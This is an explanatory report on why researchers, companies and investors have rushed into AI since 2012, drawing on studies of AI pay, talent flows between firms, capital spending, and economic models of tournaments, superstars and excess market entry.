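# Why people and companies rush into AI, and what the rush does to research quality and safety

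## Who works on AI, and how has the field grown?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise need human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a contract or writing a program. Nearly all leading systems learn from examples. Engineers run a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, on text or images while an algorithm changes the values to improve the outputs. They call the finished network a model. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, which few organisations can afford.

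Since 2012, researchers, founders and investors have moved into AI very quickly. Scholars and people inside AI companies disagree about how much of this rush comes from good evidence about the technology and how much from rivalry and imitation. They also disagree about how it affects the quality of AI research and companies' care over safety.

### The actors and what they need from each other

University researchers train the people other employers hire and still write most of the literature, but they lack computing power. Chesterman and Loy (2026) point out in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers at poorer institutions often depend on the free tiers of commercial AI systems, which the owner can restrict or withdraw at any time.

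Frontier labs are companies that train some of the most capable current AI models. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. A frontier lab needs scarce researchers and a great deal of computing power, and it has to pay for both long before its revenue covers the expense. Neolabs are new, independent AI research companies, usually founded by well-known researchers and funded before they have a product. They are in a similar financial position but have accomplished less so far. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded with other former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first large round in July 2025.

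The large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) own much of the computing power. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent it out, and Alphabet and Meta also train leading models, so a frontier lab may rent computing power from a competitor. Investors, including venture capital funds and the technology companies themselves, provide money in return for part ownership.

AI companies depend on a few chip suppliers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Much of the money investors give a lab therefore passes quickly to data centre owners and then to chip makers. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract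 with the cloud company Oracle. Chip makers, in turn, now help some of their customers borrow money.

### From 2012 to late 2026

Accounts of the field's recent growth usually start in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto entered an image-recognition competition with a many-layered neural network. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that the right label was missing from their network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained the network on two Nvidia graphics chips made for video games. Within months Google hired all three by buying the small company they had set up. Methods that use such networks, known as "deep learning", soon displaced older approaches across the field.

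A second jump came on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in conversation. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached about 53% of the population within three years, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

The number of AI publications grew from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, when they made up two fifths of all computer science publications in the database that Stanford HAI used. The world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

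Investment grew less evenly. Stanford HAI's total, which covers acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding rounds and public share offerings, rose from $15 billion in 2013 to $361 billion in 2021, then fell to $201 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and reached $582 billion in 2025, so overall investment surged two years later than people commonly assume. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71% in 2025, to 3,499, but most of the money went into a small number of deals, and 28 funding rounds exceeded $1 billion. The United States received $286 billion of that year's private investment and China $12 billion, although the Chinese figure excludes state-backed funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

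### From universities to industry

Companies have almost entirely replaced universities as the producers of leading AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, keeps a list of "notable" models, which it selects for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation counts. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, universities produced one, and partnerships between the two produced five. OpenAI alone released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The list is not a full count of AI models, but the gap between companies and universities is too large to depend on exactly which models Epoch AI considers notable.

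Cost explains much of this. According to Chesterman and Loy, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Companies also have more data.

Universities lead in publishing papers, which cost less to produce than models. They wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies wrote 11.5%, excluding papers whose authors' affiliations Stanford HAI could not establish. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. One possible reason is that companies now keep more of their work private. Companies and other developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which leaves outsiders less to check and cite.

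Counting papers by employer also hides how much academia and industry mix. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared academic, industrial and mixed teams on about 9,250 papers with public code, in four branches of AI. Purely academic papers were the largest group, but mixed teams did better with both their papers and their code, and their choice of questions and working habits leaned towards those of industry. A university affiliation on a paper is therefore weak evidence that a university set the research agenda.

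What about the researchers themselves? Earlier accounts describe a drain: Houssard cites a finding that about 70% of new AI doctorates went straight into industry. The newest figures complicate that. They come from a yearly survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, and Stanford HAI sets out the first jobs of new AI PhDs:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
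| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

(The shares also count government jobs in the total, and leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations.)

Universities hired nearly twice as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, while industry hired almost the same number. Stanford HAI interprets this as evidence against a "brain drain", which seems fair for new graduates. But the figures cover a few hundred people in two countries, and the survey records only first jobs after a doctorate, so it omits professors who leave for frontier labs and students who quit their degrees to join them.

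### How AI workers move between companies

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure which firms get AI workers once they are in industry. The researchers started from about 535 million employment records, drawn from online career profiles, and marked a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They counted one move whenever someone left such a job for another company. They then used these moves to map how workers moved between publicly listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia in each year from 2010 to 2022.

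The top tenth of receiving firms took 55.8% of incoming AI workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For workers leaving other jobs, the share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less so than hiring in the wider labour market.

Li and colleagues also tested whether past hiring attracts more hiring. In their model, a firm with *k* past hires attracts new ones in proportion to *k* raised to a power α. If α is one, a firm with twice the past hires gets twice the new ones, and if α is higher, it gets more than twice as many. For AI workers, the estimates were 1.046 in the United States, 1.035 in Europe and 1.239 in Southeast Asia, while for other workers they were all slightly below one. At the American figure, doubling past hires multiplies new ones by about 2.07. This advantage is real but slight, and it may come from lasting differences between firms, such as having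 more money, as much as from past hiring itself.

The firms at the centre of the AI network changed often. The researchers ranked companies with PageRank, a formula that scores a firm highly if it receives workers from other highly scored firms, and treated the top tenth as the core. In the United States, 72.6% of core AI firms stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% of core firms in the network of other workers.

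Investors seem to value a central position. Firms that rose sharply in the ranking were later worth about 10% more than similar firms that had not, though the estimate is imprecise and the evidence for higher earnings was even weaker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiring may not have caused the higher valuations, since better business prospects could attract both workers and investors.

This study is weak evidence about the present rush into AI. Online profiles cover some countries, sectors and firms better than others, and a keyword search misses AI work that people describe in other words. The study stops at 2022 because the records capture later moves less reliably, so it misses nearly everything since ChatGPT's release. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares in those years, and universities. It classifies each move by the job the person leaves, so a physicist's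 move from a physics post to a first job in AI counts as a non-AI move. The study therefore shows how firms divide up the people who already work on AI, but little about how people enter the field.

### Revenue and capital spending

News reports usually give an AI company's sales as annualized revenue, which is the current pace of sales over a full year, often calculated as the latest month's sales times twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than it has earned over the past year.

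Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, reported the chief financial officer's figure for the company's annualized revenue. More recent figures are less certain. At the end of September, Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. Seven weeks earlier, another press report had put it at a little over $40 billion. Revenue may have grown that fast, but the two figures may also cover different things. For Anthropic, Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cited one unnamed source for an annualized revenue of over $65 billion at the end of July.

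Capital spending, the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, rests on firmer ground, because listed companies give investors forecasts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the forecasts of the four big technology companies for 2026:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
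| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October total. That is slightly below the upper end of July's range, because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion when outside suppliers delivered capacity late. These totals cover all of the companies' capital spending, including non-AI projects such as Amazon's warehouses.

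Even so, the totals are more than five times the combined reported annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent labs. The comparison is rough, since the four companies serve many other customers and expect their data centres to earn money for years.

The strain has begun to show in the companies' accounts. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that the four companies' capital spending rose to $207 billion in the third quarter, from $113 billion a year earlier. Over the same twelve months, the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (the cash left after such spending) fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion, while Microsoft's stayed positive. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

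### Equity and safety decisions

Some of this money reaches employees as equity, a share in the company's ownership. The shares usually vest, meaning that the employee earns them over time. A common schedule at American technology firms runs for four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. Someone granted 4,000 shares on that schedule who leaves after two years keeps 2,000 and gives up the rest. If the company's value has tripled in the meantime, the shares given up are worth three times as much. Equity also ties an employee's wealth to the company's success, and so to how quickly it releases products.

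That can matter when someone has to make a safety decision, meaning a choice about how much to test, protect, delay or withhold an AI system, or how much to spend on making it safe. OpenAI made one in February 2019, when it announced a text-writing model, GPT-2, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full model that November. It made another about GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. OpenAI spent the following months testing and adjusting the model, partly by asking outside experts to provoke harmful answers, and launched it in March 2023.

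## Why do researchers and engineers move into AI?

AI companies usually offer recruits higher pay, equity, more computing power than a university can buy, able colleagues, prestige and sometimes more freedom. Recruits may also think that AI is the most important thing to work on. Because these attractions come together, it is hard to tell which of them mattered to someone who accepted an offer. Pay is the easiest to measure, and economists know far more about it than about the rest.

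### What AI researchers earn

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by linking published papers to US Census Bureau employment records. After adjusting for inflation, the pay needed to be among the best-paid 1% of researchers in industry rose from about $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. At universities, it rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The records include vested shares and exercised options but not later gains on them, so top industry pay was probably even higher.

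Average pay in industry grew much less. Men's pay rose from about $120,000 a year in the first decade to $158,000 in the second, and women's from $88,000 to $113,000. Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation over the whole period, though probably partly because the figures came to include more PhD students and part-time teachers.

Akcigit and colleagues estimated how much researchers gain in earnings by leaving a university for industry, comparing those who left with similar people who moved between academic employers. The gain was 63%, compared with 23% among scientists of all fields.

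Only about 3.4% of academic AI researchers moved to industry in 2021, up from 2.2% a year before the rise. Payroll records can't show whether most of those who stayed had no comparable offer or valued something about university work enough to forgo the money.

### Superstars and tournaments

Labour economists have two well-known explanations for why top pay can be so far above the average. Sherwin Rosen proposed the first in a 1981 paper on the economics of superstars. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars*, he started from the observation that leading performers earn far more than those just below them, although most customers can barely tell the difference.

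In Rosen's explanation, a small advantage in talent earns a large advantage in income when customers do not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and technology lets the best performer serve a huge market at little extra cost. The income gap widens as the market grows.

AI research plausibly meets both conditions. Suppose one researcher can cut the cost of training a model by 2% and another by 1%. The better researcher is worth an extra $100,000 to a company that spends $10 million on training, and an extra $100 million to one that spends $10 billion. The pay data fit this theory, under which the most talented people gain most from entering AI and gain more as computing budgets rise, while slightly less talented people can expect fairly ordinary pay.

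In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) disputes Rosen's view that stars owe their position to greater talent. He argues that people get more from following a performer whom others also know, so luck can turn one of several equally good performers into a star. A famous AI researcher may likewise be valuable partly because their name attracts colleagues and investors.

Tournament theory starts from rank. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1981, imagined two workers competing for a fixed prize, such as a promotion. Each worker's output is the sum of skill, which the worker can build up at a cost, and luck. Whoever produces more gets the higher prize, W₁, and the other gets W₂, however narrow the margin. When the two are evenly matched, each keeps investing in skill until

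C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

C′(μ) is the cost of a little more skill, and g(0) is how much that extra skill raises the chance of winning. Suppose a month of extra preparation raises the chance by two percentage points. If the winner gets $100,000 more than the loser, the month is worth $2,000 to the candidate. If the winner gets $1 million more, it is worth $20,000. Adding $50,000 to both prizes makes entering more attractive, but it doesn't make people compete harder, because that depends on the gap between the prizes.

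When luck plays a large part in who wins, extra skill improves the odds less, so employers need a wider pay gap to draw out the same investment in skill. Luck plays a large part in research, so the theory would predict wide pay gaps in AI even between people of similar ability. Lazear and Rosen give the example of a vice-president whose salary triples on promotion to president. The person's skills don't triple that day, but the prospect of the president's salary motivates everyone below. A very large package for one AI researcher could motivate junior staff in the same way, whether or not that researcher is worth the money.

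In this model, large prizes need not be wasteful. If an employer sets too wide a gap between prizes, workers overinvest, and a competitor can lure them away with a narrower gap. This result depends on employers designing the tournament and competing for workers who know the odds. It does not necessarily apply to a contest between companies, because nobody designs the prizes.

Lazear and Rosen also found that when workers differ in ability, prizes alone do not sort them well. Weaker workers try to get into firms full of strong ones, so those firms need another way to choose whom to hire. In AI, a paper at a selective conference helps them choose. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, measured how much it helps, using ICLR, a leading conference that publishes its referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers.

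One study compared accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, weighting the rejected authors to resemble the accepted ones in referees' ratings, demographics and job history. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by three percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. An accepted paper helped male students get jobs at the big firms and female students get tenure-track university jobs. It is unclear whether the men and women wanted different jobs or were offered different ones, since moves into industry depend on employers' choices as well as researchers' motives.

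### A job offer with a small chance of a fortune

Equity adds a gamble to the salary. In a hypothetical example, Job A pays $300,000 a year for four years, or $1.2 million in all. Job B pays $500,000 a year for four years, or $2 million, plus a 3% chance of equity worth $50 million. Averaged over many people who took Job B, the equity is worth $1.5 million each, which brings the job's total value to $3.5 million. About 43% of that total comes from the 3% chance that the equity pays out.

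B's salary is higher than A's, so on money alone everyone should take B, even if the equity turns out to be worthless. Risk aversion changes only how much better B looks. Economists often model a cautious person as someone who gains the same satisfaction from every doubling of wealth. With no other wealth, such a person would value B no more than a guaranteed $2.21 million, which makes the equity worth about $210,000 to them rather than $1.5 million.

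The choice becomes harder if B's salary drops to $200,000, as it might at a young company that is short of cash:

| Who is choosing | Value of B at $500,000 a year | Value of B at $200,000 a year | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone indifferent to risk | $3.5 million | $2.3 million | $1.2 million |
| A cautious person | $2.21 million | $0.91 million | $1.2 million |
| A cautious person who thinks the 3% chance is 10% | $2.77 million | $1.21 million | $1.2 million |

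At the lower salary, the cautious person prefers A, although B's expected value is nearly twice as high. Overconfidence is just enough to reverse that choice. Low-salary, high-equity jobs should therefore attract people who tolerate risk, are already rich or overrate their chances. Of those who take B at the lower salary, 97 in 100 end up $400,000 worse off than if they had taken A. Real offers are less stark because equity can also pay moderate amounts, and tax and other job prospects matter too.

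### The bidding of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began contacting researchers personally to recruit them for a new laboratory. He later said that frontier research needs the smallest group of people who can hold the whole system in their heads. According to *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전*, an article on the bidding for AI talent in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to run the laboratory. Within weeks Meta had also recruited several OpenAI researchers, including the three who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office.

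Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more than that in yearly pay. People at Meta replied that he was exaggerating by presenting such sums as normal terms. Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich three, said that he had not received a $100 million signing bonus. These statements could all be true if Meta made a few such offers and most recruits got less. But there is reason for caution about Altman's figure, because he was describing a competitor's terms while OpenAI was making counter-offers to keep its own staff.

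The same newspaper reports a still larger package, worth more than $200 million over several years, for Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's generative AI models. This figure also comes from the press rather than a published contract. Pang went to Meta, and at least three members of his team followed. Such group moves suggest that people want to keep working with particular colleagues, though Meta may have made each of them a good offer.

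Noam Shazeer's case is better evidence that money has limits as a motive. He co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer* reports that he left Google in 2021 after it decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, and that Google brought him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal with his start-up, Character.AI. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* estimates that he personally made between $750 million and $1 billion of that, assuming he owned 30–40% of the company.

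Mint reported that less than two years after returning to Google, Shazeer told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project. He left soon afterwards for OpenAI to lead research on model design. The timing suggests computing power was a motive, and Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* cites former employees who describe internal politics over access to it. In his announcement, Shazeer called the decision difficult and praised the team he was joining, but did not mention the cut. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, so equity may also have been a motive, even though he was already very rich.

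Days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. In his post, quoted in Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*, he thanked his colleagues and gave no reason for leaving. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that he had moved from science to work on coding tools before he left. An analyst in The Indian Express' *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could promise less bureaucracy and a more focused effort. Either could explain the move, but neither explanation comes from Jumper himself.

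The evidence on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company known for strong models built at low cost, is weaker. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026), a Chinese press commentary, names researchers who left for Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance, one of them for a rumoured package of nearly 100 million yuan. It also reports that ten of the nearly 300 authors listed on DeepSeek's V4 technical report are marked as departed. That is only about one in thirty, although the ten may have been unusually important. The commentary quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as calling the stability of his team the company's greatest risk, and as saying that share options had since reduced that risk considerably.

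### Freedom, computing power and belief

Researchers who leave a university often give up some freedom to publish. Akcigit and colleagues found that those who moved into industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year and were granted far more patents than comparable people who moved within academia. If researchers care about publishing, companies that restrict it should have to pay them more.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay in exchange for scientific freedom. A simple comparison of salaries would mislead, because the best scientists can get both high pay and scientific freedom. Stern therefore studied biologists finishing postdocs who had several job offers, and compared the offers each one received. Offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even among jobs outside universities. The pattern did not hold up when he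 compared offers without accounting for who received them.

Later work found wide variation around the average. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some wanted a large pay rise to give up publishing, while others would have given it up for no extra pay. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get ahead in the job market asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge, presumably because money is a better substitute for career benefits than for advancing knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more.

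Both studies concern life scientists, so they can't be used to estimate how much pay AI researchers would give up to be able to publish. They do suggest that the first to move are likely to be researchers who care more about money, or who see papers mainly as a route to status and can get that status from a well-known employer. They also raise the possibility that some of the 63% pay gain compensates for lost freedom.

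Freedom can also mean choosing what to work on, and companies compete to offer it. According to a commentary by 万, Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and joined Tencent in late 2025, said that Tencent had good problems to work on and relied more on trust than on metrics. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years, to found a company with three colleagues. The same commentary, citing Wired, says he left because making fundamental changes at a large firm requires overcoming a great deal of inertia.

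Systematic evidence on whether computing power draws researchers to companies is indirect. After 2017, when the transformer paper appeared, the yearly share of young academic AI researchers who moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the rise to the large firms' data and computing infrastructure. That is plausible, but these firms could also pay more. Reclassification may also account for part of the rise, because the study counts a firm as long-established once it is 20 years old, and Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018.

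The evidence that people move into AI because they believe the work is important comes mainly from their own statements. When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026, he wrote that he expected the next few years at the frontier of language models to be "especially formative" and that he wanted to return to research. Some researchers also choose or leave an employer because of its approach to safety. Such statements deserve some weight, especially from people who could earn well anywhere, but they may leave out financial motives, since people rarely mention pay when they announce a new job.

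### Why famous moves are a poor guide

Shazeer, Jumper and Karpathy were all working on AI long before they changed employers. Their moves show why a leading researcher might prefer one AI company to another, but they reveal very little about why a physicist or a web developer takes up AI.

They also belong to a tiny group. A recruiter quoted in Segye Ilbo estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can develop a large general-purpose model and bring it into use, while the consulting firm Bain expects US demand for all AI workers to exceed 1.3 million in 2027. A $100 million bonus would be several hundred times the average yearly pay in the census data, and journalists report such offers because they are exceptional. Someone who already has hundreds of millions of dollars may well care more about computing power than about salary, but that may not be true of a new graduate who has to pay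 rent.

Most ordinary researchers do not join a big technology firm soon after their PhD. Miserocchi and colleagues also traced the careers of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Among those with a PhD, the share working at one of the six big technology firms three years after graduation rose from 5% to 11% between 2005 and 2020, while the share in academia fell from about 61% to 47%. Most of the others worked for employers that rarely appear in reports about the bidding for talent.

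Some people may move because their current jobs have become less attractive. AAU, an association of research universities, describes a study that links growing pessimism among young American scientists to unstable government policy. The government has also tightened the vetting of foreign students. The study covers science in general and records what people say they might do, so it cannot show how many move into AI.

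Famous pay packages could still influence ordinary entrants by making the top prizes visible. In tournament theory, higher prizes draw more people in, and the invented job offer shows how overestimating the odds can do the same. Pay data cannot show whether newcomers reason this way or simply follow their peers.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns engineers. Both of the big career studies identify researchers by their publications, so they miss people who build AI systems without writing papers. The closest figure for this wider group is Bain's estimate that pay for people with AI skills has risen by 11% a year since 2019. That growth, which has little to do with nine-figure offers, is a strong incentive to learn those skills.

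## Why do companies and investors enter?

Founders and investors take much the same gamble as an employee who accepts equity in place of salary, but with far larger sums and often with other people's money. They have also seen how much a winner can make. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, less than six years after its founding. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), investors valued the company at about $2 trillion that day. The stakes of chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

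One such success is poor evidence of the next company's chances. But the prize is so large that entering can make sense even when those chances are very low.

### Small chances and large prizes

Suppose a venture capital fund buys 5% of a new AI company for $100 million. If the company ends up worth $100 billion, the fund's share is worth $5 billion, so a one-in-fifty chance of that outcome is enough to break even on average. A fund that makes twenty such investments, for $2 billion in all, can lose everything on nineteen and still more than double its money if the twentieth reaches that value. In practice, later share issues would shrink the fund's 5% and its money would be tied up for years, so it needs somewhat better odds than one in fifty, but success can still be unlikely.

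Founders risk less of their own money because investors pay for the chips and salaries, and a founder whose company struggles can usually return to a well-paid job. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that Thinking Machines lost two founders to OpenAI in January 2026 and another to Meta a few months earlier. A large company may also pay a lot for a start-up's people and technology, as Google did with Character.AI.

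Venture funds used to avoid this kind of research. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, explains why in a report that appeared in Chinese as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). A software start-up needed only a few million dollars to find out whether customers wanted its product, while a company built on new science could spend hundreds of millions over several years before it knew whether its main idea worked. Leonis argues that AI models carry the risk of scientific research but can be sold almost as quickly as software, because a lab that makes a breakthrough can have paying customers within months. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

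### When entry uses up the prize

A gamble that is good for each company can be bad for all of them together. Suppose one firm will win a $100 billion prize however many compete, entry costs $5 billion, and every firm that enters has an equal chance of winning. With *n* firms, each wins $100 billion divided by *n* on average, so it pays to enter as long as that is more than $5 billion.

| Firms that enter | Expected winnings per firm | Expected profit per firm | Total spent on entry | Left for all firms together |
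|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $95 billion | $5 billion | $95 billion |
| 5 | $20 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion |
| 10 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 20 | $5 billion | $0 | $100 billion | $0 |

Entry stops being profitable once twenty firms have entered, because their combined spending then equals the $100 billion prize. One firm makes a $95 billion profit, and the other nineteen lose $5 billion each.

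This can happen even if no firm makes a mistake. The eleventh firm spends $5 billion and can expect to win $9.1 billion, a profit of $4.1 billion. But all of that $9.1 billion comes out of the expected winnings of the ten firms already competing, so the eleven firms together are $5 billion worse off than the ten were. The newcomer ignores the $9.1 billion loss because it falls on the other firms, which economists call an externality.

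The example exaggerates the waste in one respect. Part of what an AI company spends on entry goes to chip makers as profit and to researchers as high pay, so other people gain that money. Society loses the chips, electricity and working time that could have gone to something else.

N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) that excess entry can also arise in ordinary markets, where there is no single prize. In their basic model, firms sell the same product, each pays a set-up cost, and competition leaves the price above the cost of serving one more customer. Each new firm reduces the sales of existing firms. The newcomer counts all its sales as a gain, although some of its customers have switched from a competitor, an effect they call business stealing. They proved that under these conditions the number of firms that enter is usually above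 the best number for society and never more than one below it.

This holds even though entry lowers prices in the model, because the benefit to customers is too small to cover the duplicated set-up costs. The result can reverse when products differ, since a new firm may then offer something that customers value at more than its price. AI companies fall between these two cases. They have enormous set-up costs, and their chatbots are close substitutes for one another in many everyday tasks, but they also develop different products and improve them quickly.

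### When another competitor is worth having

Another firm is more useful when the existing ones might fail. Suppose now that each entrant has an independent 10% chance of making a breakthrough, and that entry still costs $5 billion. A successful firm wins $100 billion, and if several succeed, one chosen at random gets the money. Sixteen firms will then enter.

Whether that is too many depends on how much the breakthrough is worth to everyone, including the firm that makes it:

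| Value of the breakthrough to society | Best number of firms for society | Number that enter |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 7 | 16 |
| $250 billion | 16 | 16 |
| $300 billion | 18 | 16 |

In the top row, an eighth firm is one too many. The first seven already have a 52% chance of at least one success, so another firm adds only $4.8 billion to the expected value but costs $5 billion. In the bottom row, customers and imitators gain so much that too few firms enter.

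In practice, innovators seem to keep very little of the value they create. Hindustan Times' *America's new era of private science* cites a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that firms received 2.2% of the value of innovation in the post-war American economy. If AI were typical, the danger would be too little entry. But his figure is an average over the whole economy, so we can't use it to judge a technology that might seriously harm people who neither make nor buy it. Such harm reduces the technology's value to society, and could bring it below the value of the prize.

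The example also assumes that the firms try different things. If they all train similar models in similar ways, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional firm adds little. Some new labs do take a different approach. Flapping Airplanes, co-founded by a Stanford PhD student, is looking for ways to train models on much less data. One of its founders, Asher Spector, told a conference that its advantage over the big labs was having different incentives, according to the newsletter Newcomer. AMI Labs, backed by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, is working on systems that learn about the physical world by methods other than predicting text, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. If today's dominant approach stops producing progress, such companies will have been worth funding even if most of them fail.

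Customers benefit from having a choice of AI suppliers, because buyers who can easily switch are hard to overcharge. At the same conference, the head of Factory, which sells AI coding tools, said that open models, which anyone can download and run, had grown from almost nothing at the start of 2026 to well over 10% of the text his company's systems processed. The chief executive of the data company Databricks described a tool that sends simple requests to cheaper models.

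More competitors may also prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Elon Musk and has since started River AI, calls the concentration of AI in a few labs the industry's biggest risk. He argues that having many moderately capable models is safer because no single company or person could do outsized harm. River AI sells tools for companies to train and run their own models, so he has a commercial reason to hold this view. His argument applies better to firms that build moderately capable models than to those trying to build the most powerful system first.

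### What overconfidence adds

So far we have assumed that every firm knows its odds of winning. Suppose instead that each firm competing for the fixed $100 billion prize believes it is twice as likely to win as an average competitor. Entry then looks profitable until there are forty firms, which together spend $200 billion, twice what the prize is worth.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether people behave like this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). They put students in groups of 12 to 16. In each round, every student decided, without talking to the others, whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight winners. The winners shared $50, with more for those who ranked higher. Every other entrant lost $10, and those who stayed out neither won nor lost. If a market had room for four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group, because five losses of $10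 cancel the $50. Eleven entrants would lose $20 between them.

The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill in others, such as each student's score on a trivia quiz. After each round, students learned how many people had entered, but they didn't learn their own rankings until the end. For some groups, the researchers told volunteers in advance that being good at sports or current-affairs trivia could earn them money.

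More students entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it depended on chance. The effect was strongest among those who had volunteered because they thought they were good at trivia. In that group, entrants overall lost money in the skill rounds but made money in the chance rounds. They forecast the number of entrants fairly well, so they had not overlooked the competition. Many seem to have expected that the average entrant would lose money but that they would not. Camerer and Lovallo thought these students had not considered that everyone else in the room had also volunteered because they thought they were good at trivia.

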